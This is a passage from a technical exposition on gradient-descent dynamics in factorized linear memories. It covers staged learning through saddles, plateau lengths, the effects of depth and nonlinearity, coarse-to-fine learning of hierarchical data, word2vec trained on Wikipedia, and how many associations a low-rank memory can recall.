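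If this growth started from $\alpha$ at the beginning of each plateau, the plateau would last about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\sigma_{k+1}$. It is actually shorter, because the weaker modes have been growing since training began. Their rates don't change when a stronger mode finishes. Mode $k$ therefore appears near

$$t_k \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\sigma_k},$$

and the gap between two stages is

$$t_{k+1} - t_k \approx \ln(1/\alpha)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_{k+1}} - \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\right).$$

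The table shows this for an aligned start in which both factors have size $\alpha = 0.001$ in every mode, so $s_0 = 10^{-6}$.

| Modes already learned | Plateau height | Next mode appears near |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10.5 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.45 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.5 | 6.91 |

These times are within 0.2 of the exact half-times from the logistic solution. If growth restarted at each plateau, the last mode would not appear until about time 12.

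Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this head start for random initial weights. When the strongest mode reaches ordinary size, the part of the weights outside it has size of order $\alpha^{1-\sigma_2/\sigma_1}$. With strengths 4 and 2 and $\alpha = 0.001$, that is about 0.03, so the second mode is already halfway to ordinary size on a logarithmic scale. Growing at rate 2, it takes another 1.73 units of time to get there, which is the gap in the table.

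### Greedy low-rank learning

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, describe the sequence of saddles as the output of a simple algorithm, which they call greedy low-rank learning. They state it for a symmetric memory $UU^\top$ and any smooth convex loss $f$. (Stacking $P$ on top of $Q$ brings two different factors into this form.) The algorithm starts with an empty memory and repeats these steps:

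1. Compute $-\nabla f$ at the current memory and find its top eigenvector, the direction in which a small rank-one addition lowers the loss fastest.
2. Append a tiny column in that direction to $U$.
3. Run gradient descent on all the columns until it reaches a stationary point. Stop if no further addition would lower the loss.

For a fully observed target under the squared loss, $-\nabla f$ is the residual, so the algorithm adds the target's modes in order of strength. The description is more informative when the training data include only some of the target's entries, because the stationary points are then no longer truncated versions of the target, and columns from earlier rounds can change when a new one is added.

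Li and colleagues used such a case to refute a conjecture by Gunasekar and others that gradient flow from a tiny initialization finds the solution with the smallest sum of singular values. They constructed a 4 × 4 matrix with six known entries, each equal to 1 or 100. The missing entries can be filled in to give either a rank-2 matrix whose singular values sum to 400 or a rank-1 matrix whose singular values sum to 20,002. Gradient flow finds the rank-1 solution because the greedy algorithm fits the known entries perfectly in its first round and then stops.

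Gradient flow provably matches the algorithm's first round in the limit of small initialization. The proof requires $-\nabla f$ at zero to have a unique and positive top eigenvalue, and the starting matrix to have some component along its eigenvector. The error bound shrinks slowly as the initialization gets smaller. If the top two eigenvalues are 4 and 2, reducing the bound tenfold requires a starting product 100,000 times smaller. For later rounds, the proof assumes that the flow arrives at each saddle with some component along the next direction.

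Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, reach a similar result by tracking the weights instead of their product. They allow two or more matrices, general convex losses and unbalanced Gaussian initialization, but they also require the largest singular value of the loss gradient at zero to be unique. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the flow leaves the origin along the path of a network with a single hidden unit per layer and approaches a saddle of rank one. They prove this with probability one for products of two or three matrices and with probability at least one half for longer products, and they conjecture the rest of the sequence.

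The same difficulty arises in both papers. A random start almost surely has some component along the direction of fastest escape, but it doesn't directly determine how the flow arrives at the second saddle. The flow could arrive along an exceptional direction that contains none of the next mode. Jacot and colleagues note that adding a little noise near each saddle would avoid this problem.

For a fully observed symmetric target, the exact solution rules out such a failure under Min and Vidal's conditions. In *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2023) went beyond the first stage for matrix sensing, where the loss depends on linear measurements of the target. According to Min and Vidal, this analysis separates the weights into a signal part and an error part, shows that the signal part learns the leading modes by certain times, and bounds how far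 the error part can grow. Min and Vidal consider these the most general results for matrix factorization, but say the results leave open how small the initialization must be and when to stop to get a given rank.

The evidence is therefore strongest for the simplest memory and weaker for arbitrary convex losses. Li and colleagues also tested the later stages in simulations of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries visible. With smaller initializations, gradient descent followed the greedy algorithm's path more closely through all three rounds.

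### What shortens or removes a plateau

A larger initialization shortens every gap through the factor $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and keeps training further from the saddles. For strengths 4, 2 and 1, the second plateau is at a loss of 2.5. With $s_0 = 10^{-6}$, the loss is falling at about 0.3 per unit of time when it passes this value. With $s_0 = 10^{-2}$, it is falling at more than 8 per unit of time, so the loss curve no longer shows the order in which the modes are learned.

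Wider networks need smaller initial weights to start near a saddle. Jacot and colleagues draw the entries from a distribution with variance $w^{-\gamma}$, where $w$ is the width of the hidden layers (the inner width, for a product of two matrices). As $w$ grows, an initialization with $\gamma > 1$ gets closer to a saddle and stays away from the global minima, while one with $\gamma < 1$ does the opposite. At the boundary, $\gamma = 1$, entries have typical size $1/\sqrt{w}$, which is 0.1 for a width of 100 and 0.03 for a width of 1,000. This agrees with the earlier estimate that a mode's effective starting strength is about $d\alpha^2/2$, which is no longer small when $\alpha$ is near $1/\sqrt d$.

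In experiments with products of four matrices with widths of 10, 100 and 1,000, the plateaus disappeared as the width grew if the initialization was on the large side of the boundary between large and small initializations. At the boundary they kept roughly the same length, and on the small side they became longer. The large initializations that removed the plateaus gave worse results when part of the target was hidden. When networks had to complete a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 from 20% of its entries, large initializations gave solutions of almost full rank whose test error was no better than that of predicting zero everywhere. With small initializations, the test error approached zero.

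The gap formula also shows why close singular values merge stages. If $\sigma_{k+1} = \sigma_k$, the gap is zero. Zhang and colleagues varied the spacing by training linear networks on targets with three singular values proportional to $1$, $2^{-\kappa}$ and $3^{-\kappa}$. Lowering $\kappa$ shortened the plateaus. At $\kappa = 0$, where the values are equal, only the initial plateau remained, and the network then learned all three modes together.

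A long tail of weak modes can also hide the stalls. If $\sigma_k = 1/k$, the stages are almost evenly spaced, about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ apart, but the rise of mode $k$ takes about $2.2k$ units of time, so later rises last longer and eventually overlap. In the logistic solution for an aligned start with $\alpha = 0.001$, only the first three modes have rises from 10% to 90% that do not overlap one another, and the fourth mode starts rising before the third has finished. With $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the first six rises are separate, and the seventh overlaps the sixth. For a target with hundreds of such modes, the loss would fall in a few steps and then decline smoothly, even though the modes are still learned roughly in order of strength.

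Unbalanced factors can also remove the first plateau, because a factor of ordinary size lets the small one grow at an ordinary rate from the first step. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, likewise find that if only one layer of a deep network with smooth nonlinearities starts small, the time to leave the initial plateau doesn't depend on how small that layer is.

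The loss can stall later in training even when the initial weights are large. Zhang and colleagues also started linear networks with large weights of low rank plus a small perturbation. The loss fell immediately, because the large weights could adjust without delay, and then stalled while the missing modes grew from the perturbation.

### Products of more than two matrices

Deeper products have much longer plateaus. Consider a single mode of strength $\sigma$ and a product of $N$ numbers that all start at $\alpha$ and stay equal to a common value $u$. The gradient for each number contains the product of the other $N-1$, so while $u$ is small,

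$$\frac{du}{dt} \approx \sigma\,u^{N-1}.$$

For $N = 2$, growth is exponential and takes about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\sigma$ to reach ordinary size. For $N \ge 3$, dividing by $u^{N-1}$ and integrating gives

$$\frac{1}{N-2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha^{N-2}} - \frac{1}{u^{N-2}}\right) \approx \sigma t .$$

The second term is negligible once $u$ is much larger than $\alpha$, so the escape time is about

$$t \approx \frac{1}{(N-2)\,\sigma\,\alpha^{N-2}} .$$

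The relative growth rate is constant with two matrices, but with three or more it is proportional to a power of $u$. The smallest values therefore grow slowest, and $u$ stays close to its starting value for nearly all of the time. The table shows the result for $\sigma = 4$.

| Matrices in the product | $\alpha = 0.01$ | $\alpha = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 25 | 250 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 125,000 |

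Jacot and colleagues derive the same scaling for full matrices. The loss surface has a saddle at the origin, with downward curvature when there are two matrices. When $N > 2$, all derivatives up to order $N-1$ vanish there, so the surface is much flatter.

Depth also makes the stages sharper. With two factors and $\alpha = 0.001$, the factors of the mode of strength 2 have grown to about 0.03 when the mode of strength 4 escapes, giving a learned strength of 0.001. With three factors, the equation above gives a factor size of only 0.002, twice the starting size, and a learned strength of $8\times10^{-9}$. Li and colleagues prove this advantage of depth for the first stage of symmetric products that start at a multiple of the identity matrix. In their simulations, deeper products also passed much closer to the later saddles, and most of the benefit came from adding the third matrix. *The Implicit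 Bias of Depth* (2019) had already shown that a deep matrix product with a suitable start obeys the same equations as a toy model with one equation per mode.

### Nonlinear networks and tensors

Much of this analysis extends to the first plateau of a nonlinear network, because smooth nonlinearities such as tanh are almost linear near zero. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the escape time depends on the number $r$ of layers that start at a small scale $\varepsilon$, not on the total depth. The escape time is independent of $\varepsilon$ for $r = 1$, proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r = 2$ and proportional to $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r \ge 3$. Balancedness no longer holds exactly, but they show that its drift depends on $z\phi'(z) - \phi(z)$, where $\phi$ is the nonlinearity and $z$ its input. For tanh this is about $-\tfrac23 z^3$, which is negligible while $z$ is small.

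Their networks have a single output and learn a target made of several nonlinear features. The features leave the saddle together rather than one after another, and they grow in proportions fixed by the data. This is consistent with linear memories, since a matrix with one row has only one mode. The theorem requires some linear correlation between inputs and target, and it doesn't describe what happens after the first escape.

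In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study the direction of fastest escape from the origin for networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero and is not smooth at zero. They prove that the weight matrices in this direction are close to rank one in the deeper layers. In layer $\ell$, the share of the sum of squared singular values that doesn't come from the largest one shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Early layers can have higher rank, and the paper gives an example dataset for which the first layer has rank two. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot conjecture that further saddles follow.

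A low-rank first escape does not guarantee that stages will follow. Zhang and colleagues point out that a two-layer tanh network with small initial weights also develops rank-one weights. As these weights grow, the nonlinearity becomes important and gradient flow no longer keeps them at rank one, so nothing steers the network towards the next saddle. In a linear network, by contrast, weights that start at exactly rank one stay there.

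The most complete recent result concerns tensors, which are arrays with three or more indices. In *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) replace $PQ^\top$ with a sum of terms, each a product of $\nu \ge 3$ trained vectors. The target is diagonal, meaning it is a similar sum with perpendicular vectors in each position and strengths $\lambda_i$. They prove that as the initial weights shrink to zero, the loss becomes a staircase through every stage, and each plateau has height $\tfrac12\sum\lambda_i^2$, summed over the components not yet learned. Time scales as $\alpha^{-(\nu-2)}$, as it does for a product of $\nu$ matrices.

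With three factors, the order of learning remains partly random however small the initialization is, unlike in the matrix case. Suppose the factors of a component with strength $\lambda$ all start at $g\alpha$, where $g$ is a random number of order 1. With two factors, $g$ changes the escape time from $\ln(1/\alpha)/\lambda$ to $(\ln(1/\alpha) - \ln g)/\lambda$, and the relative difference shrinks as $\alpha$ does. With three, the escape time is $1/(\lambda g\alpha)$, so $g$ matters as much as $\lambda$. For example, a component of strength 1 with $g = 2$ appears before one of strength 1.7 with $g = 1$.

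Yarotsky and colleagues compute such an escape time for every pairing of a model term with a target component, as if the pair were alone. Training learns the pairs in order of escape time, skipping any whose term or component is already taken. A model with fewer terms than the target has components may therefore miss some of the strongest components. The theorem applies exactly to learning the table of addition modulo $p$ with complex weights, where all components are equally strong and the random initialization alone determines their order. With real weights, the components form two-dimensional blocks, and the authors conjecture that each block goes through several stages of its own.

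## Which associations are stored first

In a product of two matrices, the singular values determine the order of learning, not small random differences at the start as in the tensor model. Each singular value belongs to a pattern over inputs and outputs, and that pattern may be one fact or a blend of many. Which facts are learned first therefore depends on how often each input occurs and on which inputs have similar answers.

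### The matrix that sets the order

The derivation so far treated every input as equally common. Suppose instead that input $x$ makes up a fraction $p_x$ of the training data. The squared loss is then

$$L = \tfrac12\sum_x p_x\,\lVert M^* e_x - PQ^\top e_x\rVert^2 ,$$

and with one-hot input vectors, gradient flow becomes

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = (M^* - PQ^\top)\,D\,Q, \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = D\,(M^* - PQ^\top)^\top P ,$$

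where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of frequencies. If all $N$ inputs are equally common, $D = I/N$, and these are the earlier equations slowed down by a factor of $N$.

While both factors are tiny, $PQ^\top$ is negligible and only one matrix drives their growth:

$$C = M^*D = \sum_x p_x\,(M^*e_x)\,e_x^\top .$$

The input-output correlation matrix is the average, over the training data, of the outer product of the correct output and the input. Its singular values are the rates at which patterns grow out of the initial weights, but the target $M^*$ determines each pattern's final strength.

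### Frequent pairs come first

Take facts that pair each input with its own answer, all with target strength 1. Then $C = \sum_x p_x\,u_{f(x)}e_x^\top$, its singular values are the frequencies, and each mode is a single fact. From a balanced, aligned start, the learned strength $s_x$ of fact $x$ obeys

$$\frac{ds_x}{dt} = 2p_x\,s_x(1 - s_x).$$

Every fact ends at the same strength, but the time it takes to reach half that strength, its half-time, is $\ln(1/s_0 - 1)/(2p_x)$, which is inversely proportional to its frequency. An unfactorized memory follows $dw_x/dt = p_x(1-w_x)$ and has a half-time of $\ln 2/p_x$ when it starts from zero. The table compares the two memories for three facts and $s_0 = 10^{-6}$, with the interval between 10% and 90% of final strength in brackets.

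| Frequency | Factorized memory | Single matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.8 (11.6 to 16.0) | 1.4 (0.2 to 4.6) |
| 0.3 | 23.0 (19.4 to 26.7) | 2.3 (0.4 to 7.7) |
| 0.2 | 34.5 (29.0 to 40.0) | 3.5 (0.5 to 11.5) |

The order is the same in both columns, and so are the ratios between half-times. The single matrix has no delay, and its facts improve at the same time. When the most frequent fact is half learned, the rarest has reached 24% of its final strength in the single matrix, but only 0.025% in the factorized memory. The factorized memory's loss falls in steps, from 0.5 to plateaus at 0.25 and 0.1, and then to zero.

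A single, unfactorized matrix learns all its modes together only if the inputs are equally common. If a network learns common facts before rare ones, that is therefore weak evidence of incremental rank growth, since an unfactorized memory would do the same. A learning curve with flat stretches followed by fast rises is better evidence.

Other studies of a single matrix also find that frequency matters. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) shows that under gradient descent, the gap between the best-learned and worst-learned facts widens as their frequencies become more unequal. In the small transformer that Bietti and colleagues trained on Shakespeare's characters, the associations in the second-layer key matrix also seemed to depend on frequency. Capital letters, which are rarer in the text and serve less often as triggers, had a different pattern from lowercase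 ones. This interpretation rests on one plot, which does not show when the network learned each letter.

In natural text, a word's frequency is very roughly proportional to one over its frequency rank. If facts had the same distribution, the singular values would fall like $1/k$, as in the earlier example where the later rises overlap. Gradient descent would therefore learn most of the rare facts without visible steps.

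### Equally common pairs have no order

If all $N$ facts are equally common, every singular value of $C$ equals $1/N$. The singular value decomposition is then not unique, because any orthonormal mixture of the inputs, paired with the same mixture of their answers, is an equally good mode. The data therefore provide no basis for learning one fact before another, and the loss from an aligned start has one long plateau and one drop.

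Random starting weights make some directions grow later than others, but the delays are too short to produce a staircase. Early in training, all parts of the memory grow at the same rate, so its singular directions are those of the random starting weights, and each follows its own logistic curve. If two directions start with strengths that differ by a factor of $g$, the weaker one lags the stronger by $\tfrac{N}{2}\ln g$. For large memories whose inner width is four times the number of facts, random matrix theory predicts that the largest starting strength is about 9 times the smallest. With 100 facts, the slowest direction lags the fastest by about 110 units of time, while each rise takes about 220. The plateau before the rises lasts about 690 if the typical starting strength is $10^{-6}$.

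A smaller initialization lengthens the plateau but leaves the lag between equally strong components unchanged, so the drop looks even more like a single event. This agrees with the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues made three singular values equal and saw only the initial plateau. In products of three or more factors, by contrast, the lag grows as the initialization shrinks.

The directions that grow slightly earlier are random blends of facts. If the inner width is smaller than $N$, the memory can learn only some of these blends, and the random initialization determines which. The number of blends learned doesn't by itself determine how many answers the memory can retrieve, since the right answer only has to score highest.

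### Answers that many inputs share

Facts often share answers. Suppose that $g$ of the $N$ equally common inputs have the same answer $y$. Their part of the correlation matrix is

$$\frac1N\,u_y\sum_{x} e_x^\top = \frac{\sqrt g}{N}\;u_y\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt g}\sum_x e_x\right)^{\!\top},$$

with both sums running over those $g$ inputs. The expression in brackets has length one, so this is a single mode with singular value $\sqrt g/N$. The memory learns all $g$ facts together.

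One example is a memory that maps 30 towns to their countries, where 25 towns are in France, four are in Belgium and one is in Monaco. These 30 facts have rank 3. The singular values of $C$ are 5/30, 2/30 and 1/30, and from $s_0 = 10^{-6}$ the half-times are about 46, 109 and 207, so the 25 French towns are learned first and at the same time.

Because of the square root, adding different inputs with the same answer speeds up growth less than repeating one input. Twenty-five equally common French towns make "France" grow five times as fast as a single town would, whereas one town that appeared 25 times as often would make its mode grow 25 times as fast. More generally, if the inputs that share an answer have frequencies $p_x$, the singular value is $\sqrt{\sum_x p_x^2}$, so a few very common inputs can outweigh many rare ones.

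### Groups before their members

Answers can also be similar without being the same. The Norway and Denmark example had one pair of related countries. Now add Spain and Portugal, let each country point to its own capital with strength 1, to its neighbour's capital with 0.5 and to the two distant capitals with 0.1:

$$M^* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

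The singular values are 1.7, 1.3, 0.5 and 0.5. The mode of strength 1.7 gives every country the same score for every capital. The mode of strength 1.3 separates the two regions. The remaining two modes separate Norway from Denmark and Spain from Portugal. They have equal strength, so the rank goes from 2 to 4 in one step.

The next table shows the loss and the scores for the query "Norway" once each set of modes is complete. The half-times are for $s_0 = 10^{-6}$, in the time units used earlier, where $D = I$.

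| Rank | Half-time of newest modes | Oslo | Copenhagen | Madrid | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.54 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

At rank 1 the memory has stored only an average. At rank 2 it distinguishes regions but not Oslo from Copenhagen, and it stays in this state for several units of time. It can recall individual capitals only after the last step. The first two steps remove 90% of the loss, but a count of correct answers would show no improvement during them.

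Some scores also overshoot their targets during training. Madrid's score for Norway should be 0.1, but it rises to about 0.32 before the regional mode corrects it. The peak is lower than 0.425 because the first two rises overlap slightly at this initialization. Copenhagen's score reaches 0.75 before falling back to 0.5. In an unfactorized memory with equally common inputs, every score goes straight to its target.

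Unequal frequencies change the patterns as well as how fast they grow. In the example with only Norway and Denmark, if 80% of the training data concern Norway, the leading pattern in $C$ is mostly about Norway, with Denmark weighted about a fifth as much. As Norway's error shrinks, training adjusts this pattern to fit Denmark better, and the memory settles at the best rank-1 solution. There, Norway scores 0.93 for Oslo and 0.60 for Copenhagen, while Denmark scores 0.81 for Oslo and 0.52 for Copenhagen. The memory returns Oslo for both countries throughout the plateau. The pattern that distinguishes the two countries also grows more slowly than with equal frequencies, at a rate of 0.15 instead of 0.25.

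### Why broad distinctions are usually stronger

The four-country example is a small case of a general account by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They applied their earlier logistic solution to the way people and neural networks learn categories. Children tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and simulations of nonlinear networks had shown the same order. The networks separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. The paper claims that a two-layer linear network must also learn in this order if the data are hierarchical.

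Their data come from a branching tree with the items at its tips. Each feature starts at the root as $+1$ or $-1$ and has a small chance of flipping along every branch, so items that split off recently share more features. Let $c_k$ be the similarity of two items whose most recent common branching point is at level $k$, and let $m_k$ be the number of nodes at that level. The similarity matrix of the items then has one eigenvalue for each level $\ell$:

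$$\lambda_\ell = N\sum_{k\ge\ell}\frac{c_k - c_{k-1}}{m_k}, \qquad c_{-1} = 0 .$$

The four-country matrix fits this formula exactly. Its levels have 1, 2 and 4 nodes and similarities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which gives eigenvalues of 1.7, 1.3 and 0.5. When the target maps items to features, its singular values are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues, so they have the same order.

Since $\lambda_\ell - \lambda_{\ell+1} = N(c_\ell - c_{\ell-1})/m_\ell$, broader splits are stronger than finer ones whenever similarity increases at every level towards the tips. If each node has many branches, the time needed to learn a level grows roughly with $\sqrt{m_\ell}$. With four branches per node, each level would take about twice as long to learn as the one before, ignoring differences in the similarities.

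The data may not meet the condition on similarity. Gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first, and in some data these are not the broadest. For example, changing the entries between regions from 0.1 to $-0.1$ swaps the two largest singular values, so the memory learns the regions before the average. If neighbouring countries have entries of $-0.2$ and distant ones 0.1, the modes that distinguish neighbours have strength 1.2 and are learned first. Saxe and colleagues use negative similarities of this kind to explain why people often learn middle-level names such as "bird" before "animal" or "robin".

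Saxe and colleagues also worked through an example with four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, the animals share another, the plants share a third, and each item has one of its own, such as flying for the canary. The singular values are in the ratio $\sqrt7 : \sqrt3 : 1 : 1$. If the finished network gives "canary can fly" a score of 1, its score for "salmon can fly" rises to 0.25 when it learns the mode common to all items and to 0.5 when it learns the one that separates animals from plants, then drops to zero when it separates birds from fish. They compare this to children's false beliefs, for example that worms have bones. The error on one item can rise during training even though the total error never does. They prove that a single-layer network never makes this kind of temporary mistake.

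A group must also be large enough to stand out. Suppose that a category covers $K_o$ of $N_o$ items and $K_f$ of $N_f$ features, and that its members have its features with probability $p$, while every other feature occurs with probability $q$. Saxe and colleagues define its coherence as

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}} .$$

If a category's coherence is below 1, its singular vectors can't be distinguished from noise and the network doesn't learn the category at all. Above 1, higher coherence means better recovery. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a first factor equal to 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can only just learn it.

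All of this assumes nearly uncorrelated inputs. If the data are also hierarchical, the initial weights are small and the items are equally common, the coarse-to-fine order follows from the singular values. The psychological result is less secure than this mathematical one because the comparison with children is qualitative.

### When the item vectors overlap

Fixed input and output vectors that aren't perpendicular can create an order of their own. Take two equally common facts, with an overlap of $b$ between their input vectors and $a$ between their output vectors. The singular values of the correlation matrix are

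$$\tfrac12\sqrt{(1+a)(1+b)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)} .$$

For two equally common facts stored as unit vectors, the association matrix has singular values of 0.5 and 0.5 if the two inputs are perpendicular and the two outputs are too. The memory then learns both facts at the same time. If the inputs overlap by 0.6 and the outputs do too, the singular values become 0.8 and 0.2. The memory first links what the inputs have in common to what the outputs have in common, and it distinguishes the facts much later. Learning can therefore proceed in steps even if the facts are unrelated and equally common. When inputs overlap, their correlations also affect the later dynamics, and the modes stay separate only if the input correlations share their directions with the associations.

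When there are many more facts than vector entries, every singular direction mixes facts, but frequency still strongly influences which facts are stored first. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies a single matrix trained with the cross-entropy loss on random Gaussian vectors with $n$ entries. The $i$-th most common fact has frequency proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. The first gradient is roughly $\sum_i p_i u_i v_i^\top$, where $v_i$ is the input vector, so it weights facts by frequency as before. One gradient descent step recovers about the $n^{1/(2\beta)}$ most common facts, up to logarithmic factors. For $n = 1000$ and $\beta = 1.5$, that is about 10. For rarer facts, interference from the common ones is stronger than the signal. Unequal frequencies also contribute to the oscillations that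 Cabannes and colleagues found when vectors overlap.

### A test on Wikipedia

The most complete test of this theory on natural language uses word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a vector. Training raises the inner product of two words' vectors if the words occur near each other in text and lowers it for words drawn at random. The model is a factorized memory whose inner width is the dimension of the vectors. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) exactly solved a close approximation of word2vec.

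Let $z$ be the inner product for words $i$ and $j$. The word2vec loss adds $\log(1+e^{-z})$ for pairs that occur together and $\log(1+e^{z})$ for random pairs. Small initial weights keep $z$ near zero, where

$$\log(1+e^{-z}) \approx \ln 2 - \frac z2 + \frac{z^2}{8} .$$

Since $z$ is itself quadratic in the weights, this makes the loss quartic in them. Now let $A_{ij}$ be the frequency with which the two words occur together and $B_{ij}$ the frequency expected if words were independent, each multiplied by a weight that training can assign to the pair. Up to a constant factor, the pair contributes

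$$\frac{A_{ij}+B_{ij}}{4}\,z^2 - (A_{ij}-B_{ij})\,z ,$$

which is smallest at

$$M^*_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}-B_{ij}}{\tfrac12(A_{ij}+B_{ij})} .$$

With equal weights, an entry of this target matrix is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that occur together three times as often as that, and $-2$ for words that never occur together.

Completing the square turns the loss into a squared distance from $M^*$, with each pair weighted in proportion to $A_{ij}+B_{ij}$. These weights act like the frequencies $p_x$ and in general prevent an exact solution, so Karkada and colleagues make $A_{ij}+B_{ij}$ the same for every pair. This choice stops words like "the" from dominating. They also use one matrix $W$ for both factors. This leaves the symmetric factorization of $M^*$ under the squared loss, where the eigenvalues of the learned matrix follow logistic curves from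 an aligned start.

They extend this to random starts in the limit of small weights, even when the inner width is far smaller than the vocabulary, a case Min and Vidal's theorem doesn't cover. Their derivation is not yet a full proof, because it drops terms that become small without rigorously bounding them. $WW^\top$ also can't represent negative eigenvalues, but this makes no difference in practice because the model doesn't have room for all the nonnegative ones. In their experiment, it had room for 200 of the 4,795 nonnegative eigenvalues of $M^*$.

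Both models were trained on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000. The singular values of the simplified model rose one after another and closely matched the predicted curves, even though training used random batches, finite steps and a fairly large initialization. Real word2vec behaved similarly, although its singular directions mixed a little during training. The table compares the final vectors on an analogy test ("man is to woman as king is to what?") and on MEN, which tests how well the model's similarity rankings correlate with human rankings.

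| Vectors from | Analogies correct | MEN correlation |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Simplified model | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| Direct factorization of $M^*$ | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Factorization of positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| Factorization of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts. It had been the standard theoretical target because word2vec would reach it exactly if its vectors had enough dimensions. But PMI is minus infinity for words that never occur together, so a low-rank fit uses most of its capacity on those pairs. Positive PMI, which replaces negative values with zero, matches human similarity ratings nearly as well as $M^*$ does, so the analogy results and the learned directions are stronger evidence for $M^*$.

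The first directions correspond to topics. The words closest to the strongest direction are names such as "jones", "scott" and "frank", which suggests biographies. Next comes government, with "council" and "national", followed by geography, with "located", "adjacent" and "built". These three topics are the same in word2vec and the simplified model. A military direction is 11th in word2vec and 10th in the simplified model. By the 100th direction, the nearest words no longer have an obvious theme.

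In this model, a relation such as verb tense spans several strong directions. For the difference between the vectors for "went" and "going", some of these directions relate to history or change over time. As training adds directions, the differences for pairs of this kind first become clearer and then noisier. Analogy accuracy can still remain high, because competing words also move further apart.

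Karkada and colleagues also changed one simplification at a time, using a different corpus of 41 million tokens. The quartic approximation hardly affected how the singular values grew, except that it kept them from diverging late in training. The clean separation between modes came from the equal weighting of pairs. Actual word2vec only approximates that weighting, by discarding some occurrences of common words and changing how it samples random pairs. These results are good evidence for ordered growth in a model trained on real text, but that model has a single pair of factors and learns only from pairs of words. Models that use a softmax to predict the next word from a long context have a different loss and a much larger target.

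In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) explain why the same target should also have a coarse-to-fine order within a subject. They use WordNet, a database that records facts such as that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. On average, $M^*_{ij}$ falls roughly exponentially with the distance between two words in this hierarchy. For an idealized binary tree in which the entries depend only on distance and decrease with it, they prove that the strongest eigenvector has the same sign everywhere and that the main splits then weaken from the root down. Splits at the same height have equal eigenvalues, as the two pairs of neighbouring countries do, so a factorized memory should learn "bird or fish" and "tree or flower" at about the same time.

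This structure appears in vectors computed directly from the eigenvectors of $M^*$ for many small subtrees of WordNet. It also appears in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model from Google. The Gemma vectors come from a finished model, so they support the predicted geometry but don't show whether training added the broad splits first.

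## How many associations a low-rank memory can recall

A factorized memory that has learned only its strongest modes may already answer every query correctly, even though it is still far from its target matrix. Retrieval only requires the right answer to score highest, while the squared loss penalizes every score that differs from its target. The number of associations a memory recalls therefore need not equal its rank.

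### Many items on a circle

The memory of 30 towns had rank 3 because many towns shared a country. A low-rank memory can also recall many items that each have their own answer. Place $N$ items evenly on a circle of radius one, with item $i$ at angle $\theta_i = 2\pi i/N$, and put each item's answer at the same angle as the item. The score of answer $j$ for item $i$ is the inner product of the two points:

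$$\cos\frac{2\pi(i-j)}{N} = \cos\theta_i\cos\theta_j + \sin\theta_i\sin\theta_j .$$

Each term on the right is the product of a number that depends only on $i$ and a number that depends only on $j$, so the $N \times N$ table of scores has rank 2. A factorized memory with one-hot vectors needs an inner width of only 2 to produce it. The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less, so the memory recalls all $N$ items, however large $N$ is.

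The drawback is that the margins shrink as the number of items $N$ grows. The nearest wrong answer scores $\cos(2\pi/N)$, which leaves a margin of about $2\pi^2/N^2$. The margin is 0.19 for 10 items, 0.002 for 100 and 0.00002 for 1,000. With 100 items, the scores would have to be about 2,300 times larger for a softmax to make the right answer 100 times as probable as the nearest wrong one. The cross-entropy loss allows scores to grow like this, but the squared loss doesn't.

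This memory recalls every item while barely reducing the squared loss. If the target gives every right answer a score of 1 and every wrong answer 0, it is the identity matrix, whose singular values are all 1. An empty memory of 100 items has a loss of 50. Multiplying the circle's scores by $2/N$ gives one of the best rank-2 approximations to this target, and its loss is 49, only 2% lower.

### Fixed random vectors

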